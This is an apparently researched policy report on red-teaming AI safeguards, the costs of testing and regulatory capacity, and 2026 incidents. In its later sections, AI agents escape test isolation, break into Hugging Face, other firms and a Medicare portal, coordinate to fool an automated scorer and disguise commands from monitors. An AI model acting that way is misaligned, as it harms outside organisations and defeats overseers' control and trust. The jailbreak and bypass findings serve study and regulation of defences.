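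Human testers attacked the first version. Anthropic invited 405 participants through the bug-bounty firm HackerOne, explained how the system worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417, since Anthropic had to infer the hours from usage logs and a survey). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six of the questions at that level, so the filters let some forbidden material through.

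This version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could sell such a product. A filter that refused everything would score even better on every measure of attack success, so an efficacy result means little without the same version's refusal rate.

Anthropic then built a second version that was practical to use, with cheaper filters that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. No human attackers tested this version. Sharma and colleagues instead ran automatically composed attacks against it, including 5,681 whose methods they had kept out of the training data. The filters raised the share of attacks blocked from 14 per cent to over 95 per cent.

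The size of such a reduction may be more informative than the success rate with or without filters. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, an earlier release of the same model, with ordinary safety training but no filters, gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent, and the original filters cut this to 0.5 per cent. The later release without filters had a much higher rate, 86 per cent, on the other set of attacks, partly because the graders used different standards. Yet the filters reduced successful attacks by a factor of 28 for the earlier release and at least 17 for the later one.

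One submission in the human test seemed to defeat the system completely. Anthropic traced it to a programming error in the software around the output filter. The error let the model send up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the filter had flagged a problem. The filter itself had worked, so a test of the filter alone would have missed the error.

### The second generation of filters

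*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a later set of input and output filters with much lower refusal rates. Across 695,000 attempts, the attackers found 13 serious bypasses. Four of these were general methods, which took an average of 27 hours each to discover. The fixed test in 2025 had given little indication of such bypasses, although the two systems tested were not identical.

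Anthropic tried three replacements. The first is a single filter that reads the model's answer together with the user's request. The second runs a filter that needs little computation on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The third, used in production, makes the first-stage filter a simple calculation on the model's internal signals, which adds almost no computation because the model produces those signals anyway. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a bypass as serious if it produced answers to more than five of them that scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. To count as general, a method had to produce answers to all eight.

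| Filter | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts | General methods found in the bounty | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
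| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The firmest result here is that the production version needs about a thirtieth of the older filters' computing. If those older filters added roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs, the new ones add less than 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. A regulator who hears that a strong filter is too expensive now has a published counterexample, at least for a large developer with access to its model's internal signals. The benefits agency, which rents its model, could not build this kind of filter itself.

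Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent in 2025, but their own older filters had already reached 0.073 per cent, and two of the designs that are simpler or use less compute refuse less than the final one. They measured the 0.05 per cent on a month of real traffic in December 2025, while running the filter in the background. On a service with 100 million queries a day, that rate would mean 50,000 refusals daily. Some of those would be real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower, but the mistakes probably fall mostly on chemists and biologists. Anthropic found that its first filter, which uses little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional filter did.

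The production version has the lowest rate of serious bypasses, but that rate is based on a single success. A second would have doubled it to 0.0101 per 1,000 attempts, worse than both the single and the two-stage filter. Its advantage over the older filters could also be due to chance. If the production version and the older filters were equally easy to bypass, with the same small chance of success on each attempt, the production version would still have had one or none of the 14 bypasses about 15 per cent of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the filters protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments over the course of the testing. The evidence favours the production version but doesn't establish how much better it is.

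The results also depended on who did the testing. In the bounty programme, 569,000 attempts produced no general method of bypassing the two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools. A compliance file containing only the bounty results would have been accurate but would have omitted the most important fact about the filter, that general methods of bypassing it exist.

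### How long experts need

Evaluators can also measure a safeguard by how long experts take to defeat it, since they may eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute does this by having its own staff pose as attackers and look for a general way around the safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the older system, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

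This roughly fortyfold increase shows that mitigations can make attacks much harder. But it compares only two systems, and the institute did not find similar progress across all systems. Simple, widely available attacks defeated some very recent releases, while others took specialists many hours to defeat. The same model was often much easier to defeat on subjects other than biology. The institute also found a general attack method for every system it tested, and the answers these attacks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

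That finding seems to contradict Anthropic's report of thousands of hours of testing without anyone finding a general method of attack. Much of the difference comes from who did the testing. In Anthropic's first test, about 183 people spent a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each, and many of those hours were spent learning the task. Seven hours from a professional attacker may be a stronger test than several hundred from newcomers. Hours of testing are therefore a useful measure only if the report states who did the testing and what they knew beforehand.

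The time needed to break a system's defences can also drop suddenly. An expert who needs seven hours to invent an attack may need ten minutes to repeat it, and so may anyone else once it is public. Automation can also cut the time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds general attack methods against the best-defended systems. A figure in expert-hours therefore applies to the day of the test, and an official reading it a year later should assume that it has fallen unless the developer has since strengthened the defence.

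Models with openly published weights are the hardest case because anyone can strip their safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights, and the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. When the UK AI Security Institute assessed this method for open protein models in October 2026, it found the method effective and selective, but the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. Regulators can therefore learn little about the version of an open model that an attacker will run by testing the version the developer released.

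The 2025 competition gives little support for assuming that newer and more capable models are more secure, so regulators have little reason to skip some of this testing on that basis. The UK AI Security Institute compared the models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to the selected attacks, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks that the effort a company puts into its defences matters far more. Astra's results fit this explanation, since OpenAI trained it specifically against attacks, but they don't show that the next capable model from another company will do as well.

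### One system on several measures

Whether Anthropic's filters passed a regulator's test could depend on which measure the regulator chose. If the rule allowed fewer than one serious bypass per 100,000 attempts, the production version would pass with about 0.5, the single and two-stage filters would pass with about 0.9, and the older filters would fail with 1.9. If the rule required a filter to withstand any one attacker for 40 hours, all four would fail, because the only serious bypass of the production version took 30 hours and someone found a serious bypass of each of the others sooner. Under a rule against general bypass methods, the production version would pass, and the two-stage filter's result would depend on whether the experts outside the bounty programme counted.

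The rate per attempt is the easiest of these to distort. Attackers made about 114 attempts an hour against the production version. If they had doubled their attempts by adding hopeless messages and still found only one bypass, the rate would have halved with no change in the filter. A developer could cause this without cheating, by paying participants for speed or relying on automated tools. The time to the first success is less sensitive to wasted messages, but it depends on one person's skill and luck.

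Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the attacks in OpenAI's automated test for planted instructions, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18, and the result is among the best that any developer has published. But if attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. Whether Astra is secure enough for the benefits agency depends on how many letters an attacker can get into the case files before somebody notices.

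The right measure also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Building a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable answers about most of them. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten independent steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because real attackers can retry and can look up some steps elsewhere. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic pays for general methods and worries less about isolated answers.

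Someone who wants to read a neighbour's benefits file needs to succeed only once. A filter could block every general method of attack and still let through one message that works, so a result of "no general method found" would be nearly worthless to the agency. The agency would learn more by running an adaptive test on its own assistant, using both planted letters and typed messages, and measuring how often an attacker with a realistic number of attempts obtained at least one file.

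## What it costs to test each system

An adaptive test of the benefits agency's assistant would take a small team several weeks. The agency could probably pay for one such test. But a regulator may be responsible for thousands of systems, many of which change several times a year, and it has to find enough people to test them.

### What one test involves

The work begins with scoping, when the testers and the system's owner agree which attackers to imitate, what counts as a failure and which parts of the system the testers may probe. Each extra threat model adds work. For the benefits assistant, testers have to write trick questions that a logged-in claimant could ask, and they also have to forge letters with hidden instructions and get them through the agency's scanner.

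The testers then need accounts, a working copy of the system and made-up case files, since nobody should attack a database of real claimants. For advanced models, they may need two versions, one with its normal safeguards and one with reduced or no safeguards. Developers frequently give American government evaluators the second kind, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Testers can use it to learn what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but they can only learn how hard that is by testing the protected version. Outside testers may get neither version. Developers often deny full access to organisations they have no relationship with, according to Hatheway's opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

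Expert time is usually the largest cost, and published figures for it vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed a little over seven hours to defeat one well-protected model. Attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme spent roughly 1,740 hours on the production version of its filters, estimated from the number and rate of their attempts. Anthropic's first test with human attackers took an estimated 4,720 hours. The seven-hour figure covers only the time until the expert succeeded, while the two larger figures include many hours of unsuccessful attempts. A regulator has to budget for those hours as well, because testers don't know in advance whether they will succeed.

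Prize competitions look much cheaper, but the prize money is only part of the cost. Gray Swan's 2025 competition paid $171,800 in prizes for a month of attacks on 22 models, or about $7,800 per model and less than 10 cents per attempt. The organisers also had to write the scenarios, run the models and settle appeals, and most participants probably earned little or nothing. A competition to break a regional bank's credit-scoring system would attract far fewer volunteers.

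Computing costs little when the test is a simple chat. OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output for GPT-5.5, its flagship in early June 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). An attempt with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost two cents. The 2,995 clean tests that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $60, and the 3 million that rule out a rate of 1 in a million would cost about $60,000. The larger test would cost about $2,600 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Tests of agents cost more because an agent may work through dozens of steps in each attempt.

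Someone also has to judge the answers. At 30 seconds each, 2,995 answers take one person 25 hours, and 3 million take almost 15 years of full-time work, so very large tests depend on automated judges. Agents are harder to judge because mistakes may not show in the final result, so the judge has to examine all the steps. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way.

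If the testers find a weakness, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to check the fix. Gekker and colleagues suggest a specification might allow two weeks to repair urgent faults and four weeks for other high-priority ones. If a system changes every three months, a four-week test, a four-week repair and a retest could take up most of the time between versions.

A 200-hour test might divide as follows. The hours are assumptions, chosen to be modest beside the published bounties.

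| Part of the test | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Scoping | 20 |
| Access and set-up | 20 |
| Attacks | 100 |
| Judging and reporting | 30 |
| Retesting after a fix | 30 |

At an assumed full cost of €100 an hour, this test costs €20,000, and running it four times a year costs €80,000. Specialists may well charge more. Gekker and colleagues describe commercial red-teaming as "often expensive" but give no prices.

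The official European estimate is much lower. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected verification to cost the supplier of a high-risk system between €3,000 and €7,500, enough for 30 to 75 hours at the same rate. The Commission put the price of an average high-risk system at about €170,000, so four 200-hour tests a year would cost nearly half as much as the system. The estimate predates ChatGPT by more than a year and is little help in estimating the cost of attacking an assistant built on a language model.

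### From one system to ten thousand

The total work is a product of four numbers:

hours per year = systems × versions per year × threat models × hours per test

Suppose a regulator is responsible for 10,000 systems, each has four material updates a year, and every version gets one 200-hour test that covers all its threat models. Testing would take 8 million hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so the regulator would need about 4,700 testers. In the table, one input changes at a time.

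| Change to the illustration | Hours a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 million | 4,700 |
| One version a year | 2 million | 1,200 |
| Eight versions a year | 16 million | 9,400 |
| Two threat models, tested separately | 16 million | 9,400 |
| 7 hours per test (one expert's time to a success) | 280,000 | 165 |
| 1,740 hours per test (Anthropic's later bounty) | 70 million | 41,000 |
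| 4,720 hours per test (Anthropic's first human test) | 189 million | 111,000 |

Four versions a year may be too few for products built on the newest models. OpenAI replaced its flagship twice between June and September 2026, which would mean eight versions a year if that pace continued. An agency that rents its model is subject to these changes and adds its own whenever it edits the instructions or connects a new database. Someone has to decide which of these changes need a full test, since not all of them do.

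The number of systems is the hardest input to find a source for. The European duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and 10,000 is only a round figure. If the true number were 2,000 or 50,000, the total would be five times smaller or larger.

Hours per test matter most, because the published figures differ by a factor of almost 700. Regulators can also choose this input more easily than any other. At seven hours per system, 165 people could test every system, but they would find only what an expert can find in a working day. The seven hours also exclude scoping, access and reporting.

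### Who could do the testing

The two government institutes with the most relevant experience are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, before the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding nearer $15 million, because it also received a $10 million government loan spread over two years. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

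At $100 an hour, $10 million pays for 59 full-time testers and $80 million for about 470, with nothing left for computers, managers or research. If both institutes did only 200-hour tests, they could test about 1,100 of the 10,000 systems after each of four updates a year. Neither institute is responsible for checking credit-scoring systems.

CAISI's funding and number of completed evaluations give another estimate of the price of a test. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so it had received about $26 million by then, apart from the loan. That is at most about $650,000 per evaluation. The true figure is lower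 because the centre also does research and standards work. But much of its testing concerns what a model could do for an attacker in cyberwarfare, biology or chemistry, so a regulator would still have to pay for tests of the filters and the deployed system.

More money would help only gradually, because qualified staff are hard to hire and keep. A bill before the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that people who can test models can easily earn more in private companies. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI has also lost two directors since April 2026, one after four days in the post.

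Europe has more officials but fewer specialists in attacking models. The Commission listed more than 125 staff at its AI Office in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officers. The office has since become responsible for supervising many systems as well as models. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected national authorities to have between one and 25 full-time posts per member state. If all 27 states had hired 25 people, and all 675 had only run tests, they would supply 1.15 million hours a year, about a seventh of what the illustration requires. In practice, many will handle complaints, read documentation and advise companies.

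### Pre-release review in the United States

The United States has tried to examine individual models before release, which concentrates effort on very few systems. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gives the government no veto, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

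The government nevertheless restricted two companies' models within a month, in one case using a different legal power, export controls. On 12 June it used them to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, as TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

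De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and OpenAI's restricted release lasted two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access by August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. It also had not defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when the 30 days run out.

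Technical testing seems to have had little influence on these decisions. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among senior officials and business leaders. Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House staff member, mentions reports of a stop-work order at CAISI, but Hindustan Times and Transformer both cite people who say that internal testing continued.

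The same essay adds the cost of delay, which testers' invoices don't include. Developers recover much of the expense of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay loses them part of that income. For a leading model, this loss could easily exceed the cost of the test. It also gives developers a reason to prefer short reviews, even when evaluators want to check more.

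The White House finalised its framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The public record therefore covers a handful of models and shows how long the government restricted them, but not how many hours evaluators spent testing them or what they found.

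The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, which would add capacity from outside the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on the developers for money. An extra assessor would add time and expense, which the paper calls manageable without giving a figure. That may be true for a few models a year, but several thousand systems would overwhelm these centres too.

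### Attackers that no commercial team can imitate

A regulator cannot buy an adequate test against the most dangerous attackers, highly resourced states, because no commercial service can fully simulate them. Such a state might recruit an employee, exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, or break into a building. Gekker and colleagues write that companies can generally hire teams to imitate persistent non-state groups and some leading cyber-capable institutions.

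A test can start by giving the testers some of these advantages. Gekker and colleagues propose giving elite teams an insider's login, simulated access to the network, entry to the premises and full knowledge of the system. This shows how far an intruder could get with that access, but not whether a real state could obtain the login or what other methods it has. Government teams with access to intelligence could imitate a state attacker more closely, but few people have the skills.

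This limitation matters most for the developer's own security. If a commercial team fails to steal a model's weights, the regulator has some evidence that criminals would fail too, but little evidence that a foreign intelligence service would. The limitation matters less for the benefits agency, because its most likely attackers are fraudsters and curious neighbours, whom an ordinary test can imitate well.

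### Four ways to reduce the work

Regulators could automate the attacks, reuse tests of shared models, test riskier systems more deeply, or examine a random sample. The table shows each option for the example of 10,000 systems updated four times a year, using assumptions explained below.

| Approach | Hours a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| 200-hour test of every version | 8 million | 4,700 |
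| Automated attacks and retests | 3.3 million | 1,950 |
| Shared models tested once per version | 1.7 million | 1,020 |
| Three risk tiers | 1.7 million | 1,000 |
| Random sample of 59 systems | 11,800 | 7 |
| Random sample of 59 in each of eight areas | 94,400 | 56 |

The automation figure assumes that software does 90 per cent of the attacking and retesting, which cuts the 200 hours to 83. Automating both tasks fully would still leave 70 hours, because people have to agree the scope, arrange access, judge doubtful results and write the report. Automation could also reduce those 70 hours if many systems used the same interfaces and report formats.

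Automated attacks such as the UK AI Security Institute's are already good enough to use, and a program can repeat them after every update at little cost. But a tool can miss a weakness specific to one system, as AutoAttack sometimes did with image classifiers. For checks of a company's own security, Gekker and colleagues expect tools to verify access controls and find misconfigured infrastructure fairly soon, while some other tools need research breakthroughs that may take years.

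Reuse saves more if many products are built on a few models. The table is based on 20 shared models, with 1,740 hours of deep testing for each version, and a 40-hour local test for each version of every deployed system. The deep tests take only 8 per cent of the total. Nearly all the remaining work is in the local tests, so the saving depends on how much a regulator can safely leave out of them.

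The benefits agency could reuse a finding about how often its model obeys instructions hidden in documents, but not findings about its scanner, filter settings or database account's permissions. It would also need to get the results from the developer, and Gekker and colleagues say that organisations which deploy other companies' AI cannot reliably assess those companies' security. Reuse would not help with many credit-scoring systems, because a bank may train its own model on its customers' data.

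Tiering is based on the idea that some systems need less attention than others. In the table, 100 systems get 1,740 hours per version, 900 get 200 hours, and the other 9,000 get an eight-hour check. The results depend on which systems are in each tier. Computing power used in training is a convenient way to divide them because a developer knows it in advance. De Mooy objects that developers can stay just under a threshold, that more efficient methods make it obsolete, and that further training can add capabilities without crossing the threshold.

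The executive order sorts models by cyber capability instead, which is closer to the danger it addresses. But R&D World points out that cheap open models and small specialised ones currently fall below the order's threshold. A small model with access to every claimant's file can seriously harm claimants even if it has little cyber capability. For ordinary high-risk systems, a regulator would do better to set the tier by what the system can access and decide, as the AI Act partly does by listing sensitive uses.

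Random sampling is by far the cheapest approach. If 5 per cent of systems have a serious fault, a regulator needs to test only 59 systems for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with a fault. That number comes from the formula for clean tests and is the same whether the population is 10,000 or 100,000. Separate samples for each of the eight areas in Annex III, such as employment or education, would need 472 tests and 56 full-time testers. National authorities could manage that between them if they hired the right people.

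These numbers hold only if a test always detects the fault. If it misses half of the faulty systems, the regulator needs 119 tests for the same chance of finding one. The regulator also needs a complete list to sample from, because providers who fail to register may be the ones with the most faults to hide.

A clean sample does not show that any particular system is free of faults. If all 59 sampled systems pass, up to 5 per cent of the population could still be faulty. In a population of 10,000, that is up to 500 systems, possibly including the benefits assistant, and the regulator would not know which ones they were.

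Sampling may also be too rare to change providers' behaviour. With 59 tests among 10,000 systems, each provider has a 0.59 per cent chance of selection in a year. If a provider expects a €1 million fine when the regulator finds a fault, its average loss is €5,900 a year, while running four tests of its own would cost €80,000. For the average loss to match the cost of testing, the regulator would have to sample 8 per cent of systems, or 800 a year. That would take 94 testers 160,000 hours, still a fiftieth of the work of testing every version.

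## What incidents and monitoring reveal

A regulator that can test only a sample of systems will learn of many weaknesses only after something has gone wrong. In each of three unusually well-documented incidents from 2026, a developer was testing an AI agent when the agent broke into another organisation's computers, without the developer intending it to.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer found it | Developer told the organisation | Public announcement |
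|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation instead. The models had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

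The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and got out through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned an intrusion into its own systems, and the company connected the two cases a day later.

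OpenAI had received warnings for two months. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the package service, and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the security test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity took the service down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

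OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the test's answers online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If that conclusion is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

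The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI chose the dates, which excluded the May warnings and the later intrusion into its own systems. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, often unreliably. OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their work is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week, but only weak evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

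### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Irregular is the security company that helped to produce *AI Security Priorities*, so the mistake happened among specialists.

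In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Random inspection would probably have missed these six runs. An inspector who read 3,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had a 12 per cent chance of seeing any of them, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. The inspector could have found the fault in seconds by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine.

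### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent was allowed to use the internet, so isolation could not have protected anyone, and it lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When a Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way in. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor.

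Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the slow notification from nearly 100 pages of correspondence that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to report it. The company emailed the report to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

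### What a reviewer could have caught beforehand

A review of documents might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but only if the reviewer had asked for the dated result of a connection test, which would have shown that the machines were online. Both companies believed the machines were offline and could honestly have signed a statement saying so. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths before a test among the measures that could have helped.

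At OpenAI, a reviewer with a diagram of the test environment could have seen that many supposedly separate agents shared one login to a service with a route to the outside. The reviewer could also have asked whether the tasks were solvable, since the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Finally, the reviewer could have asked who had the authority to stop a run and what signs should lead them to do so. After the incident, OpenAI committed to defining which teams must respond to such behaviour and who decides on a pause.

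No document could have listed software flaws that nobody had discovered. It is also hard to imagine a threat model written in early 2026 that included hundreds of isolated agents organising a joint attack. That behaviour became clear only once the agents were running, although signs of it had begun to appear in May.

The shutdown also exposed a gap in OpenAI's inventory. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still in use. Officials who rely on a developer's list of models should ask how the developer knows the list is complete.

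### Containing the tests

All three break-ins happened during tests. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models mainly protects the model from intruders, so a regulator that orders attack tests should also require protection for everyone else.

The incidents suggest what such rules would cover. Isolation should not depend on a single service or setting, and testers should try to break out of the environment before agents run in it. Fictional targets should not share names with real companies. Somebody has to watch each run and be able to stop it.

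A sealed test environment is less realistic, and a model may behave differently in it. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how much realism justifies the risk of looser containment. Containment rules can also be proportionate to what a system can do. A credit-scoring model that only returns a number cannot attack other systems, and the benefits agency can test its assistant on made-up files with the outside connections removed. Strict containment matters most for capable agents tested without their usual safeguards.

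### What monitoring adds

Monitoring is the continuous collection and checking of records while a system runs. It can reveal attacks that no tester thought of, but only if somebody reads the records and acts on them. Anthropic had evidence of its first incident in April but did not look for it until July. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June but let the run continue. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but the break-in had begun on a Saturday, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

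False alarms make monitoring harder. A monitor that caught all six of Anthropic's bad runs but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100 would have raised about 1,400 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. A regulator therefore needs to know the monitor's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate, and how many people are available to investigate the alarms.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It calculates that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An official could check whether staff follow this rule by comparing the time of each past alert with the time somebody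 paused the run.

Agents may also tamper with the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only in small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but regulators should ask for logs from a system the agent cannot reach.

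For the benefits assistant, a simple monitor could check every file the assistant opens against the identity of the person logged in. It would catch a leak without recognising the message that caused it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. It will also require organisations that use these systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to preserve the evidence in all three 2026 cases.

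### Vulnerability reports and bounties

In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, who can then fix it before others exploit it. A bounty scheme pays for such reports. Both bring in outsiders whom a regulator does not have to employ, and produce dated records of how quickly an organisation reads reports, confirms them and fixes the flaws.

A repaired flaw is weak evidence that the product is now secure. OpenAI reported one flaw in the package service to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and two days later the agents were getting out through another. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a company that records none may have a secure product or may not be reading the reports it receives.

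Services Australia had a mailbox that staff checked once a day. In November the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, a daily check is too slow. A regulator can easily test such a channel by sending it a message and timing the reply.

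### Who must report, and how soon

| Rule | What must reach the authorities | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code of practice | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases | In practice from December 2027 |
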